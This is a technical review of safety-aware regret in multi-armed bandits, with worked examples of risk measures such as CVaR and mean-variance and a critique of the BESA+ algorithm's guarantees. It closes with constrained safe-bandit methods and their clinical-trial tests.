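# Safety-aware regret in multi-armed bandits and its extension to Markov decision processes

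## What are bandits, Markov decision processes and regret?

A multi-armed bandit is a simple mathematical model of learning by trial and error. A learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, called arms. Each choice, or pull, earns a random reward from that arm's distribution, which the learner does not know at the start. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a situation, called the state, which the learner's actions can change. In both models, regret is the reward that the best choice would have earned minus the reward that the learner earned while learning which choice was best.

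Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* traces the study of bandits to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who objected to the cruelty of running a medical trial blindly to its end when the evidence already favoured one treatment. The name came two decades later, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied how people learn by having them play a machine with two levers and unknown pay-offs. The machine was called a "two-armed bandit", after the slang for a slot machine.

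### Regret in a bandit

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets out the basic version. There are N arms and T rounds. In each round the learner pulls one arm and sees its reward, a number between 0 and 1, but learns nothing about what the other arms would have paid. Rewards are independent of each other, and the distribution behind an arm never changes. In a drug trial the arms are treatments, the rounds are patients arriving one after another, and the reward is how well the treatment worked. (The assumption that all patients come from one fixed population is an idealisation, as Slivkins admits.)

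Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a, and μ⋆ for the largest of these means. The expected regret after T pulls is

R(T) = E[ Σₜ (μ⋆ − μ(aₜ)) ],

where aₜ is the arm that the learner pulls in round t. The arm with mean μ⋆ is the benchmark. It helps to group the pulls by arm. If Δ(a) = μ⋆ − μ(a) is the gap of arm a, then the regret is the sum, over all arms, of Δ(a) times the expected number of pulls of a. Bounding regret therefore comes down to counting how often the learner pulls the wrong arms.

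The benchmark here is the arm with the highest mean reward, which may differ from the arm with the highest total reward in a particular run. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call regret against this benchmark "pseudo-regret". They prefer it because chance alone shifts an arm's total reward by roughly √T, so a comparison with the luckiest arm would hide the much smaller quantity that depends on how well the learner learns.

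What matters most about regret is how fast it grows with T. Take two arms that pay either 1 or 0, with success probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. A learner that tosses a fair coin in every round pulls the worse arm half the time and loses 0.05 per pull on average, forever. Its regret is linear in T. Lattimore and Szepesvári ask of a good learner that its regret be sublinear, meaning that R(T)/T, the average loss per pull, goes to zero. Here is how three growth rates compare:

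| Regret after T pulls | Total, T = 10,000 | Total, T = 1,000,000 | Average loss per pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 · T (linear) | 500 | 50,000 | 0.05 in both cases |
| √T (square-root) | 100 | 1,000 | 0.01, then 0.001 |
| 4.9 · ln T (logarithmic) | 45 | 68 | 0.0045, then 0.00007 |

The 4.9 in the last row comes from a lower bound on regret that goes back to Lai and Robbins in 1985. The bound applies when arms pay 1 or 0 and the strategy learns reliably, meaning that its pulls of worse arms grow more slowly than every positive power of T on every such problem. (Without this condition, a learner that always pulls the first arm would violate the bound, since it has zero regret whenever that arm is best.) In the long run, each worse arm adds at least Δ(a)/kl(μ(a), μ⋆) · ln T to the regret. The divergence kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how easily data can distinguish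 a success rate of p from one of q. For 0.5 against 0.6 it is about 0.0204, and 0.1/0.0204 is 4.9. Over a million pulls, the bound amounts to roughly 680 pulls of the worse arm.

Logarithmic regret is also achievable, as Slivkins's analysis of the Successive Elimination algorithm shows. The learner pulls all remaining arms in turn and keeps a confidence interval around each arm's average reward. After n pulls of an arm, its interval has half-width √(2 log T / n) and contains the true mean with high probability. The learner permanently drops an arm once the top of its interval falls below the bottom of another's. An arm with gap Δ stays in play until its interval has shrunk to about the size of Δ, which takes on the order of log T/Δ² pulls. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes about log T/Δ in total.

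That bound goes to infinity as Δ goes to zero. A tiny gap is hard to detect, but each pull of the worse arm also adds little regret. The worst case lies in between, at a gap of about 1/√T. Telling the arms apart then takes about 1/Δ² = T pulls, so the learner runs out of time before it is sure, and its regret is on the order of T · 1/√T = √T. With N arms the worst case is of order √(NT), and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe an algorithm that matches this rate. A single algorithm can therefore have logarithmic regret on any fixed problem as T grows and square-root regret on the hardest problem for each T.

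All of these rates are averages over runs, and a single run can do much worse. The best-known bandit algorithm, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), always pulls the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. Its expected regret is logarithmic, but Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the chance of a run with regret proportional to T shrinks only as a power of T.

### States, policies and the Bellman equation

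In a bandit, a pull can change what the learner knows but not the options or rewards of later pulls, so the learner never has to plan. Lattimore and Szepesvári count this among the main limits of the framework.

A finite MDP removes that limit. It has finitely many states and actions. When the learner takes action a in state s, it receives a random reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. An episode is a run of H steps, after which the environment resets to its start. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, or from a given step to the episode's end.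 A bandit is the special case with a single state and H = 1 (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023, *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*).

If the rewards and transition probabilities are known, finding the policy with the highest expected return is a matter of working backwards. Let Qₕ(s, a) be the best expected return from step h onwards for a learner that is in state s and takes action a now. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, give the recursion, the Bellman equation, in this form:

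Qₕ(s, a) = E[R(s, a)] + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · max Qₕ₊₁(s′, a′).

The sum runs over next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ in each of them. There is no reward after step H, so Q at step H + 1 is zero. From this we can compute Q at step H, then at step H − 1, and so on back to the first step. Taking the action with the largest Q at every step gives an optimal policy. This policy is Markov, so also using the past cannot increase the optimal expected return.

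A two-step example shows what the second term in the equation is for. In the start state the learner can *grab*, which pays 0.8 and leads to a poor state, or *wait*, which pays 0.3 and leads to a rich state. Whatever the learner does at the second step, the poor state pays 0.1 and the rich state pays 0.9. The episode then ends. Working backwards, the second-step values are 0.1 and 0.9, so at the first step

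- Q₁(start, grab) = 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9,
- Q₁(start, wait) = 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2.

Waiting is better by 0.3. A learner that treated the first step as a bandit would compare only the immediate rewards, 0.8 for grabbing and 0.3 for waiting. It would soon be certain that grabbing has the higher immediate reward, grab in every episode, and lose 0.3 each time. More data would not help, because its estimates of the immediate rewards are already correct and it ignores the rewards that follow. This error cannot occur in a bandit, where an action affects only the immediate reward.

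### Episodes that reset, and runs that never do

For an MDP with episodes, regret is defined almost as before. If the learner follows policy πₖ in episode k, its regret for that episode is the expected return of the best policy minus the expected return of πₖ, and the total regret is the sum over K episodes. A learner that always grabs has regret 0.3 · K, which is linear. A learner that tries grabbing in twenty episodes and always waits after that has regret 6, however large K becomes. The sum is well-behaved because of the reset. The learner and the benchmark start every episode in the same state, and a bad action in one episode affects later ones only through the information the learner gains from it.

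Many problems offer no reset. A robot, a patient or a company has one continuous history. For a single run of T steps, Lattimore and Szepesvári compare the learner's total reward with T · g⋆, where g⋆ is the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy can reach. The Bellman equation changes accordingly. There is no last step to work back from, so the equation asks for one number g and a value v(s) for each state such that

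g + v(s) = max { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) }

holds in every state, with r(s, a) for the mean reward and the maximum over actions a. The difference v(s) − v(s′) says how much more a good policy would collect in the long run by starting from s than from s′.

The benchmark g⋆ describes a policy that has acted well from the start, whereas the learner may be in a state that policy would never have reached. If the learner can always get from any state to any other in reasonable time, this difference hardly matters, because a mistake loses at most the reward missed on the way back. But suppose that in the example above the poor state gives a reward of 0.1 at every step and the rich state 0.9, forever, and the learner can't move between them. Then one exploratory action at the first step can trap the learner in the poor state, where it loses 0.8 in reward on every later step.

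### Scoring a distribution by more than its mean

So far, the best arm has been the one with the highest mean. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (Sani, Lazaric and Munos, 2013) uses the example of a clinical trial to explain why this can be the wrong standard. The treatment that works best on average may have widely varying effects and harm some patients, so a doctor may reasonably prefer one that is slightly less effective on average but more consistent. Expressing this preference requires a score for the whole distribution of outcomes, and three such scores recur throughout the literature.

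Mean-variance is the oldest. It goes back to Markowitz's work on investment portfolios in 1952, and in the form

μ − ρσ²

it subtracts from the mean μ a penalty proportional to the variance σ². At ρ = 0 only the mean counts, and a larger ρ means more aversion to risk. Notation is a nuisance here. Sani and colleagues minimise σ² − ρμ, so *their* ρ measures tolerance for risk and is the inverse of the ρ above. *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure* (2016) uses their convention too, and gives it a helpful reading: the coefficient is the exchange rate that comes out of minimising variance while holding the expected return at a required level.

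Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad end of the distribution. At tail level τ it is the average outcome in the worst fraction τ of cases. Wang and colleagues define it by

CVaR(X) = max over b of { b − E[(b − X)⁺]/τ },

where (b − X)⁺ is the shortfall of X below b, or zero if there is none. The formula looks nothing like an average of bad cases, but a little calculus connects the two. Raising b by a small amount gains that amount in the first term and loses it P(X < b)/τ times over in the second. Raising b therefore pays as long as the chance of falling below it is less than τ, and the best b sits at the τ-quantile. Putting that value back in leaves the average of the worst τ of outcomes. At τ = 1 CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as τ goes to zero it tends to the worst possible outcome.

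The third score is entropic risk, (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)]. Marthe and colleagues explain that it is risk-averse when λ is negative, risk-seeking when λ is positive, and approaches the mean as λ goes to 0. For a normal distribution it equals μ + λσ²/2, which is mean-variance with ρ = −λ/2. For other distributions the two scores differ, because the exponential gives extra weight to outcomes far down the lower tail when λ is negative.

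Even with only two arms, these scores can produce a different ranking from the mean. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, while arm B gives 0.7 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. B has the higher mean, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so B is the benchmark under ordinary regret, and each pull of A adds 0.13 to the regret.

Under the mean-variance criterion, A scores 0.5 for every ρ because its reward has no variance. The variance of B is 0.9 × 0.49 − 0.63² = 0.0441, so B scores 0.63 − 0.0441ρ. The two scores are equal at ρ = 0.13/0.0441, or about 2.95, and A is the better arm for any larger ρ.

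Under CVaR, A again scores 0.5 at every tail level. For B, the shortfall for any b between 0 and 0.7 is b with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise, so the expression to maximise is b − 0.1b/τ. At τ = 0.1 this is zero for every such b, and it only falls beyond 0.7. The CVaR of B is therefore 0, which is correct because B pays nothing in the worst tenth of cases. At higher tail levels the best choice is b = 0.7 and the score is 0.7 − 0.07/τ, which exceeds A's 0.5 once τ exceeds 0.35. This example also shows why the max form is useful. Many texts define CVaR as the mean of X given that X is at or below its τ-quantile. The two definitions agree for continuous rewards, as Wang and colleagues note, but they differ for B at τ = 0.5. The quantile is then 0.7 and every outcome is at or below it, so the conditional mean is 0.63, while the true average of the worst half is 0.56.

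The scores also differ in what they treat as risk. An arm C that pays 0.5 with probability 0.9 and 1 otherwise never pays less than A and sometimes pays twice as much, so nobody should prefer A to C. Mean-variance nevertheless ranks A above C once ρ exceeds about 2.2, because C has variance 0.0225 and the formula penalises deviations above the mean at the same rate as those below it. Aboutalebi, Precup and Schuster (2019) raise this objection to variance in *Learning Modular Safe Policies in the Bandit Setting*. They also object that CVaR may miss how much an arm varies over the rest of its range, and they conclude that the right notion of safety depends to some extent on the problem.

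The choice of score changes the benchmark for a learner. An algorithm with logarithmic ordinary regret pulls A only some multiple of log T times and spends nearly all its time on B, so about one pull in ten gives no reward for as long as it runs. This is close to perfect behaviour if arms are scored by their mean, but if they are scored by CVaR at τ = 0.1, the algorithm pulls the wrong arm almost every time.

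For bandits, Aboutalebi and colleagues addressed this by defining a safety-aware regret, which replaces the mean of an arm's reward distribution with any chosen score of that distribution. They ended by asking whether something similar could be defined for MDPs. This is harder because an arm has only one reward distribution to score, while an MDP offers several candidates: the return of a whole episode, the future return from each state at each step, or a separate tally of harm done along the way. Which of these yields a regret that a learner can keep sublinear, and under what assumptions? Do any of them still make sense when a single bad action can't be undone?

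## How does safety-aware regret work in a bandit?

In an adaptive clinical trial, the results so far influence which treatment the next patient gets. Aboutalebi and colleagues start from a weakness of ordinary regret in such trials. It compares treatments by their mean outcome, which is sensitive to outliers, especially while the sample is small. A few remarkable recoveries can put a treatment ahead even if it does less for most patients.

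Aboutalebi and colleagues therefore let the practitioner choose what "best" means. A safety value function v gives each reward distribution a score, with higher scores for distributions that the practitioner judges better or safer. Write v(a) for the score of arm a and v⋆ for the highest score among the arms. The safety-aware regret after T pulls is

R(T) = E[ Σₜ (v⋆ − v(aₜ)) ] = Σₐ (v⋆ − v(a)) · E[Nₐ(T)],

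where Nₐ(T) is the number of times the learner has pulled arm a. If v is the mean, this is ordinary regret. For any other v, bounding the regret is still a matter of counting pulls of the wrong arms.

As before, arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, and arm B gives 0.7 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. The last column shows the regret of a learner that pulls A 1,000 times and B 9,000 times.

| Score v | v(A) | v(B) | Loss per pull of A | Loss per pull of B | Regret after 10,000 pulls |
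|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0 | 130 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0 | 60 |
| Mean-variance, ρ = 5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.09 | 815 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4,500 |

The regret from a pull depends on which arm was pulled, not on the reward it returned. Under CVaR at τ = 0.1, a pull of B adds 0.5 to the regret even in the nine cases out of ten where the reward is 0.7. A learner with small safety-aware regret can still cause harm while learning, because it has to pull the dangerous arms to find out that they are dangerous. The regret only records how often it does so.

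### Which scores can a learner estimate?

A learner never sees v(a). It has n rewards from the arm and must estimate the score from them. Aboutalebi and colleagues call v *well-behaved* if it has an estimator with two properties:

- The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly v(a).
- Changing any one of the n rewards moves the estimate by less than γ/n, for some constant γ.

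McDiarmid's inequality requires the second property. It implies that the probability of such an estimate exceeding its expected value by ε or more is at most exp(−2ε²n/γ²), and the same bound holds for falling short by ε or more. Because the estimate is unbiased, its expected value equals the quantity being estimated.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the mean-variance score μ − ρσ² is well-behaved with any γ above 1 + ρ. Changing one of n rewards moves the sample mean by at most 1/n. The unbiased sample variance is the average of (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/2 over all pairs of rewards. Each reward appears in a fraction 2/n of the pairs, and changing it moves each of those terms by at most 1/2, so the variance also moves by at most 1/n. The score therefore moves by at most (1 + ρ)/n.

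Aboutalebi and colleagues also count the standard deviation and CVaR as well-behaved, and here they are mistaken.

If one of n rewards changes from 0 to 1 while the rest stay at 0, the sample variance rises from 0 to 1/n, so the sample standard deviation rises from 0 to 1/√n. At n = 10,000 this rise is 0.01, a hundred times 1/n, and no fixed γ can bound the change by γ/n for every n. This happens because the square root is infinitely steep at zero. One fix is to score an arm by √(ε + σ²) for some small positive ε, which limits the steepness.

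CVaR has the opposite defect. Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud (2014), in *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety*, estimate it by the average of the lowest ⌈τn⌉ of the n rewards. Changing one reward moves that average by at most 1/(τn), so the second property holds with any γ above 1/τ. But this estimator is biased, and so is every other. Consider an arm that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The expected value of any estimator applied to n rewards from this arm is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. *Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) states that a function of p has an unbiased estimator from n such rewards if and only if it is a polynomial of degree at most n. The CVaR of the arm is max(0, (p − 1 + τ)/τ), which is flat up to p = 1 − τ and then rises in a straight line, so it isn't a polynomial. The standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) isn't a polynomial either, so it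 fails both properties. The variance p(1 − p) is a polynomial of degree 2, so it can be estimated without bias from two rewards.

The bias always makes an arm look safer than it is. When τn is a whole number, the estimate equals the largest value, over all b, of b minus 1/τ times the average shortfall below b. The expected value of this maximum is at least the maximum of the expected values, which is the true CVaR. When τn is not a whole number, rounding it up can only raise the estimate further. For rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the bias is (1 − τ)/(2(n + 1)). With τ = 0.1 and ten such rewards, the estimate is the lowest reward, which averages 0.091, while the true CVaR is 0.05.

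Comparing arms on equal numbers of rewards doesn't cancel the bias, because it differs between distributions. For example, an arm that always gives a reward of 0.07 has no bias. It is better than the uniform arm under this score, but with ten rewards from each, the uniform arm has the higher estimate on average.

The bias has a limited effect on the theory. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bias after n pulls is at most of order 1/(τ√n), so it falls below a fixed fraction of any given gap Δ after order 1/(τ²Δ²) pulls. From then on, a proof can use McDiarmid's inequality as before, but it must replace the assumption of no bias with one about how fast the bias shrinks, and its constants get worse. The definition of safety-aware regret doesn't change, because v(a) exists whether or not it can be estimated without bias.

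### BESA+, step by step

The learning algorithm is a modification of BESA ("best empirical sampled average"), which Baransi, Maillard and Mannor introduced in 2014. With two arms, BESA+ does the following in round t:

1. If it has pulled either arm fewer than log t times (the natural logarithm), it pulls that arm. A random shuffle decides which arm it checks first.
2. Otherwise it counts the pulls of each arm and takes the smaller number, n.
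3. It draws n of the recorded rewards at random from the arm with the longer record, without replacement, and keeps the whole record of the other arm.
4. It estimates v from each set of n rewards and pulls the arm with the higher estimate. In a tie it pulls the arm with fewer pulls so far.

The subsampling in step 3 replaces the confidence intervals of UCB. Suppose one arm has 1,000 recorded rewards and the other has 10. The average of the 1,000 is nearly exact, but the average of the 10 is mostly noise. If the algorithm compared these averages directly, a good arm with an unlucky start would never be pulled again. Subsampling compares the average of the 10 with the average of 10 rewards drawn at random from the 1,000, which makes both equally noisy. Occasionally the leading arm's subsample has a low average, and the other arm gets another pull. Exploration therefore adjusts automatically,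 without a tuning parameter or knowledge of the distribution family.

This fails when the leading arm's rewards don't vary. Aboutalebi and colleagues give the example of an arm that always pays r, for some r below 0.5, and an arm whose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. The uniform arm has the higher mean, but with probability r its first reward is below r. Every subsample from the fixed arm is then exactly r, so the uniform arm loses every comparison, BESA never pulls it again, and regret grows linearly. *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2017) states that BESA has logarithmic regret for rewards between 0 and 1, but this example shows that the guarantee needs a further condition on the arms.

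This is why step 1 forces some pulls. They add little regret, since each arm gets at most ⌈log T⌉ of them, or ten in a run of 10,000 rounds, and no reliable learner can have regret below order log T anyway. Other descendants of BESA handle the problem differently. For example, *Sub-sampling for Efficient Non-Parametric Bandit Exploration* (2020) drops forced exploration and compares one leading arm separately with each of the others in every round.

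### Are log t forced pulls enough?

Aboutalebi and colleagues prove two theorems about BESA+, both assuming that v is well-behaved and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The first shows that with two arms whose scores differ by Δ, the expected safety-aware regret is at most a constant times log T, plus another constant. Both constants depend only on Δ and γ. The second extends the logarithmic bound to any number of arms, in which case BESA+ runs a knockout tournament of two-arm comparisons in each round and pulls the winner.

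The first theorem can't be right as stated, again because of the fixed arm. Suppose that arm gives a reward of 0.4 and v is the mean, which is well-behaved. If the running average of the uniform arm's rewards is below 0.4 after each of its forced pulls, the uniform arm never wins a comparison, and BESA+ pulls it only when forced to. The chance of this is at least 3.9% in a run of 10,000 pulls, which has ten forced pulls, and still about 2.2% in a run of a million, which has fourteen. Such a run loses 0.1 on nearly every pull, so these runs alone contribute about 39 to the expected regret at T = 10,000 and about 2,200 at T = 1,000,000. That is a 56-fold increase, whereas log T grows by half.

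The chance that the average of n uniform rewards is below 0.4 shrinks roughly like exp(−0.061n). With n = log T, this chance is about T to the power −0.061, so for large T the expected regret grows at nearly T to the power 0.94, which is barely better than linear. The second theorem includes the case of two arms, so it also fails.

Forcing more pulls fixes this. Forcing c · log t pulls of each arm is enough if c is large enough, but the required c depends on the gap, which the learner doesn't know. It is about 16 in this example and larger for smaller gaps. Forcing (log t)² pulls works for any gap. By McDiarmid's inequality, the chance of a wrong comparison in round t then shrinks faster than any inverse power of t, so the expected number of wrong comparisons over an endless run is finite. Regret is then of order (log T)² instead of log T, with about 85 forced pulls of each arm in the first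 10,000 rounds. The repaired version also works with a biased estimator if the bias goes to zero as n grows.

### What the experiments found

In the companion paper *Learning Reliable Policies in the Bandit Setting*, Aboutalebi, Precup and Schuster first compared BESA+ with plain BESA on the fixed arm and the uniform arm. They ran the simulations for 10,000 steps with r at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and averaged over 200 runs. BESA's regret was almost linear, while that of BESA+ levelled off. This is a real improvement. At r = 0.4, BESA gets stuck permanently after the first reward in 40% of runs, which alone adds about 400 to the expected regret. BESA+ stays stuck for all 10,000 steps in about 4% of runs. But the BESA+ curve, with about eight stuck runs out of 200, looks flat beside a BESA curve with at least 80, and 10,000 steps are too few to distinguish logarithmic regret from the slow leak described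 above.

Another simulation in the companion paper varied the differences in mean and variance between two arms. One arm had mean 1 and a variance between 0.1 and 1, and the other had variance 1 and a mean between 0.1 and 1. The first arm is better for every positive ρ. Regret was highest where the differences in mean or variance were small. The difference in means became almost irrelevant when ρ was raised from 1 to 10 and decisive when ρ was lowered to 0.1.

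Aboutalebi and colleagues then ran two experiments with 20 arms, one using CVaR at the 10% level and the other using mean-variance, and averaged each over ten runs. BESA+ compared favourably with the standard algorithms they tried. But ten runs are few for an algorithm whose weakness is an occasional very bad run. If one run in 25 got stuck, two out of three such experiments would include no stuck runs.

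The last test used survival times of lung-cancer patients who had received either a standard treatment or a new one. The experimenters replayed the completed trial. Each time an algorithm chose a treatment, they drew one patient at random from those who had received it and used that patient's survival time, sorted into ten categories, as the reward. According to the companion paper, the second treatment had the higher mean because of outliers, but more of its patients died early. With ρ = 1, the first treatment scores higher, and BESA+ had lower regret than BESA, UCB, Thompson sampling (which pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best one) and two algorithms by Sani and colleagues.

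Three of those five competing algorithms aim for the highest mean, so their target was the other treatment. Their regret on this measure shows that the choice of v matters, but it is little evidence of which algorithm learns faster. The meaning of ρ = 1 also depends on the unit of reward, because multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the mean by ten and the variance by a hundred. Aboutalebi and colleagues acknowledge a noticeable gap between clinical trials and bandit problems. Part of the gap is that a bandit learner receives each reward before it makes the next choice, whereas survival takes months or years to observe.

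### Scoring the arm or scoring the learner's rewards

Six years earlier, Sani and colleagues had put risk into regret differently. They apply mean-variance to the learner's own sequence of rewards and compare the result with that of the sequence the best arm would have produced. In an extreme case they describe, one arm always gives a reward of 0, the other always gives 1, and the goal is the lowest possible variance. A learner that alternates between the arms gets a sequence with variance 1/4, while one that picks an arm at random and keeps it gets a sequence with no variance. Under their definition, the first learner's regret is 1/4 per round and the second's is zero. Safety-aware regret is zero for both learners, because each arm on its own has zero variance and so the two are equally good.

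If a learner gives a share w of its pulls to one arm and the rest to another, and the two means differ by Γ, the variance of its rewards is about the weighted average of the two arms' variances plus w(1 − w)Γ². The second term is the extra penalty for dividing pulls between arms with different means, which Sani and colleagues call the exploration risk. Because it is quadratic in the numbers of pulls, the regret is no longer a sum of losses from individual pulls, as *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure* points out.

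Safety-aware regret makes learning harder. The first algorithm of Sani and colleagues, MV-LCB, works like UCB and has total regret of order (log T)² on a fixed problem with a single best arm. But when two arms have equal scores and different means, it keeps pulling both, and its regret stays at Γ²/4 per round, where Γ is the difference between the means. Their second algorithm, ExpExp, explores for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to one arm. Its worst-case total regret is at most 2K·T^(2/3) for K arms, compared with order √T for the usual problem.

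A learner that switches arms can fall further short of the best arm than its safety-aware regret per pull indicates if CVaR is computed over its whole reward sequence. At τ = 0.5, arm A scores 0.5 and arm B scores 0.56, so a learner that alternates between them has a safety-aware regret of 0.03 per pull. About 5% of its rewards are zeros from B, and 50% are rewards of 0.5 from A. The worst half of the sequence consists of all the zeros and most of the rewards from A. It averages 0.45, which is lower than either arm's score and 0.11 below B's.

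Mixing never helps here because CVaR is a maximum over b of expressions that are linear in the reward distribution. This makes it convex, so the score of a mixture is at most the average of the arms' scores. The same is true of mean-variance, because mixing adds variance, and of entropic risk with negative λ. For all three, the shortfall of the whole sequence is at least the average safety-aware regret per pull, apart from sampling noise, which makes safety-aware regret the more lenient measure.

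*A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria* (Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi, 2018) shows how the two measures relate for a large class of scores. Over a finite run, the best policy may switch arms depending on the rewards received so far. But if the score is continuous in a suitable sense and quasiconvex (no mixture of arms scores higher than the best arm in it), always pulling one arm is optimal in the long run. The paper's algorithm, U-UCB, applies the score to each arm's recorded rewards, adds a bonus that shrinks with the number of pulls, and pulls the arm with the highest total. It pulls each worse arm on the order of log T times.

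Multiplying those pull counts by the gaps gives a logarithmic bound on safety-aware regret too. The argument requires only that the score changes little when the distribution changes little, and that the distribution of recorded rewards approaches the true one quickly, so it works without an unbiased estimator. CVaR meets both requirements when extreme rewards are rare enough, as they are for any rewards between 0 and 1. U-UCB therefore has the guarantee for CVaR that BESA+ lacks. To get a logarithmic rate for the full regret of the sequence, Cassel and colleagues also assume that the cumulative distribution isn't flat at the level τ. Arm B with τ = 0.1 violates this assumption, because the chance of a reward at or below x is exactly 0.1 for every x from 0 up to 0.7. Without the assumption, their bound is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

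A learner that rarely pulls worse arms does well whether regret scores each arm separately or the whole sequence of rewards. The two measures differ mainly when arms tie or nearly tie, and the appropriate choice depends on who bears the risk. Medical treatment favours scoring the arms, because each patient receives one treatment and is no worse off if the previous patient received another. Scoring the whole sequence suits an investor, who bears the swings that come from changing strategy as well as the risk of each strategy. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* also scores each arm separately, using CVaR, and describes whole-sequence regrets as less interpretable.

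Others scored arms one at a time before Aboutalebi and colleagues. Maillard's *Robust Risk-Averse Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2013) looked for the arm with the best value of a risk measure, and bounded the regret with high probability instead of on average. Maillard had already objected that the regret of Sani and colleagues penalises switching between equally good arms. *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2014) allowed any function of the mean and the variance.

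Galichet and colleagues use CVaR in their algorithm, MARAB, but they analyse only the limit in which τ goes to zero, where the learner pulls the arm with the highest minimum reward so far. They measure regret by the mean and assume that the arm with the best minimum also has the best mean. MARAB is deliberately pessimistic, and Galichet and colleagues admit that an arm with poor early rewards may hardly ever be pulled again, much like the uniform arm under BESA.

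Aboutalebi and colleagues add the freedom to choose any v, but the benchmark is always a single arm. *Risk-sensitive Bandits* (2025) shows that many measures of variability reach their optimum at a mixture of arms. For example, if v rewards variance instead of penalising it, the arms that always pay 0 and always pay 1 each score 0, while an even mixture of them scores 1/4. Safety-aware regret cannot count that mixture as better. With the convex scores above, no mixture can beat the best single arm.

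That leaves the question with which Aboutalebi and colleagues close, whether a similar regret could be defined for MDPs.

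## How do bandit regrets treat safety as a separate signal?

A drug trial produces two kinds of result. A treatment may cure a patient, and it may also cause nausea or an infection. To use any of the scores above, the experimenter would first have to merge benefits and side effects into one number. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, keep them apart. Each pull gives a reward and a safety cost, both between 0 and 1, with unknown means μ and ν. The experimenter sets a tolerated mean cost α. An arm is safe if ν ≤ α, and the benchmark is the safe arm with the highest mean reward, μ⋆. The regret is

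R(T) = Σₜ max( μ⋆ − μ(aₜ), ν(aₜ) − α ).

Pulling a safe but less effective arm adds the lost reward to the regret, while pulling an unsafe arm adds either the lost reward or the excess cost, whichever is larger. An unsafe arm with a reward above μ⋆ doesn't reduce the regret, because its lost reward is negative and the pull therefore adds the excess cost. The definition needs at least one safe arm, and a placebo with no benefit and no side effects can serve as one.

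The maximum counts one unit of excess cost the same as one unit of lost reward. This weighting is a choice, and measuring a trial's side effects on a different scale would change the regrets but not the benchmark.

### Optimism about both reward and cost

The learner knows neither mean, so it has to find out which arms are safe by pulling them. The main algorithm of Chen and colleagues works as follows:

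1. Pull every arm once.
2. In each later round t, compute an upper confidence bound U on every arm's mean reward and a lower confidence bound L on its mean cost.
3. Keep the arms with L ≤ α. These are the arms that could still be safe, given the data.
4. Among them, pull the arm with the highest U.

After n pulls of an arm with average reward m, U is the largest q for which n · kl(m, q) is at most log t + 3 log log t, where kl is the divergence used in the Lai and Robbins bound. L is the smallest q that meets the same condition with the average cost in place of m.

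Step 3 keeps an arm unless the data show that it is unsafe. If the algorithm required proof of safety instead, an arm without data would never qualify and the learner could not start. The algorithm therefore deliberately pulls some unsafe arms until the data rule them out. An arm whose mean cost exceeds α by Γ drops out after order log T/Γ² pulls. If an arm's mean reward falls short of μ⋆ by Δ, step 4 stops choosing it after order log T/Δ² pulls, as in an ordinary bandit. An arm with both defects is pulled order log T/max(Γ, Δ)² times.

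Precisely, the expected number of pulls of a wrong arm is at most

(1 + ε) · log T / max{ kl(μ, μ⋆), kl(ν, α) } + a lower-order term,

for any ε > 0. The first divergence counts only if μ < μ⋆ and the second only if ν > α. The number of unsafe pulls and the regret are therefore both logarithmic in T. A matching lower bound has the sum of the two divergences in place of their maximum, so the algorithm may pull an arm with both defects up to twice as often as necessary.

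The lower-order term grows quickly as the gaps shrink, so Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't depend on the gaps. With K arms, the expected regret is at most √(28KT log T) + 6K log log T + 32. No such bound can hold for the number of unsafe pulls, because an arm whose cost is only slightly above α is practically indistinguishable from a safe one.

Chen and colleagues ran a test on data from an arthritis trial that compared five doses of a drug and recorded how many patients responded and how many had infections. With a tolerance of 0.21 for the infection rate, the 75 mg dose is the best safe arm, with a response rate of 0.469. The 150 mg dose is also safe, with a response rate of 0.465. If the tolerance were 0.20, the 150 mg dose would be unsafe, because its infection rate is 0.209. Chen and colleagues estimate that the learner would then need about 100,000 rounds before it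 gave that dose less than a third of the time. Each pull of that dose would count as unsafe but add only 0.009 to the regret.

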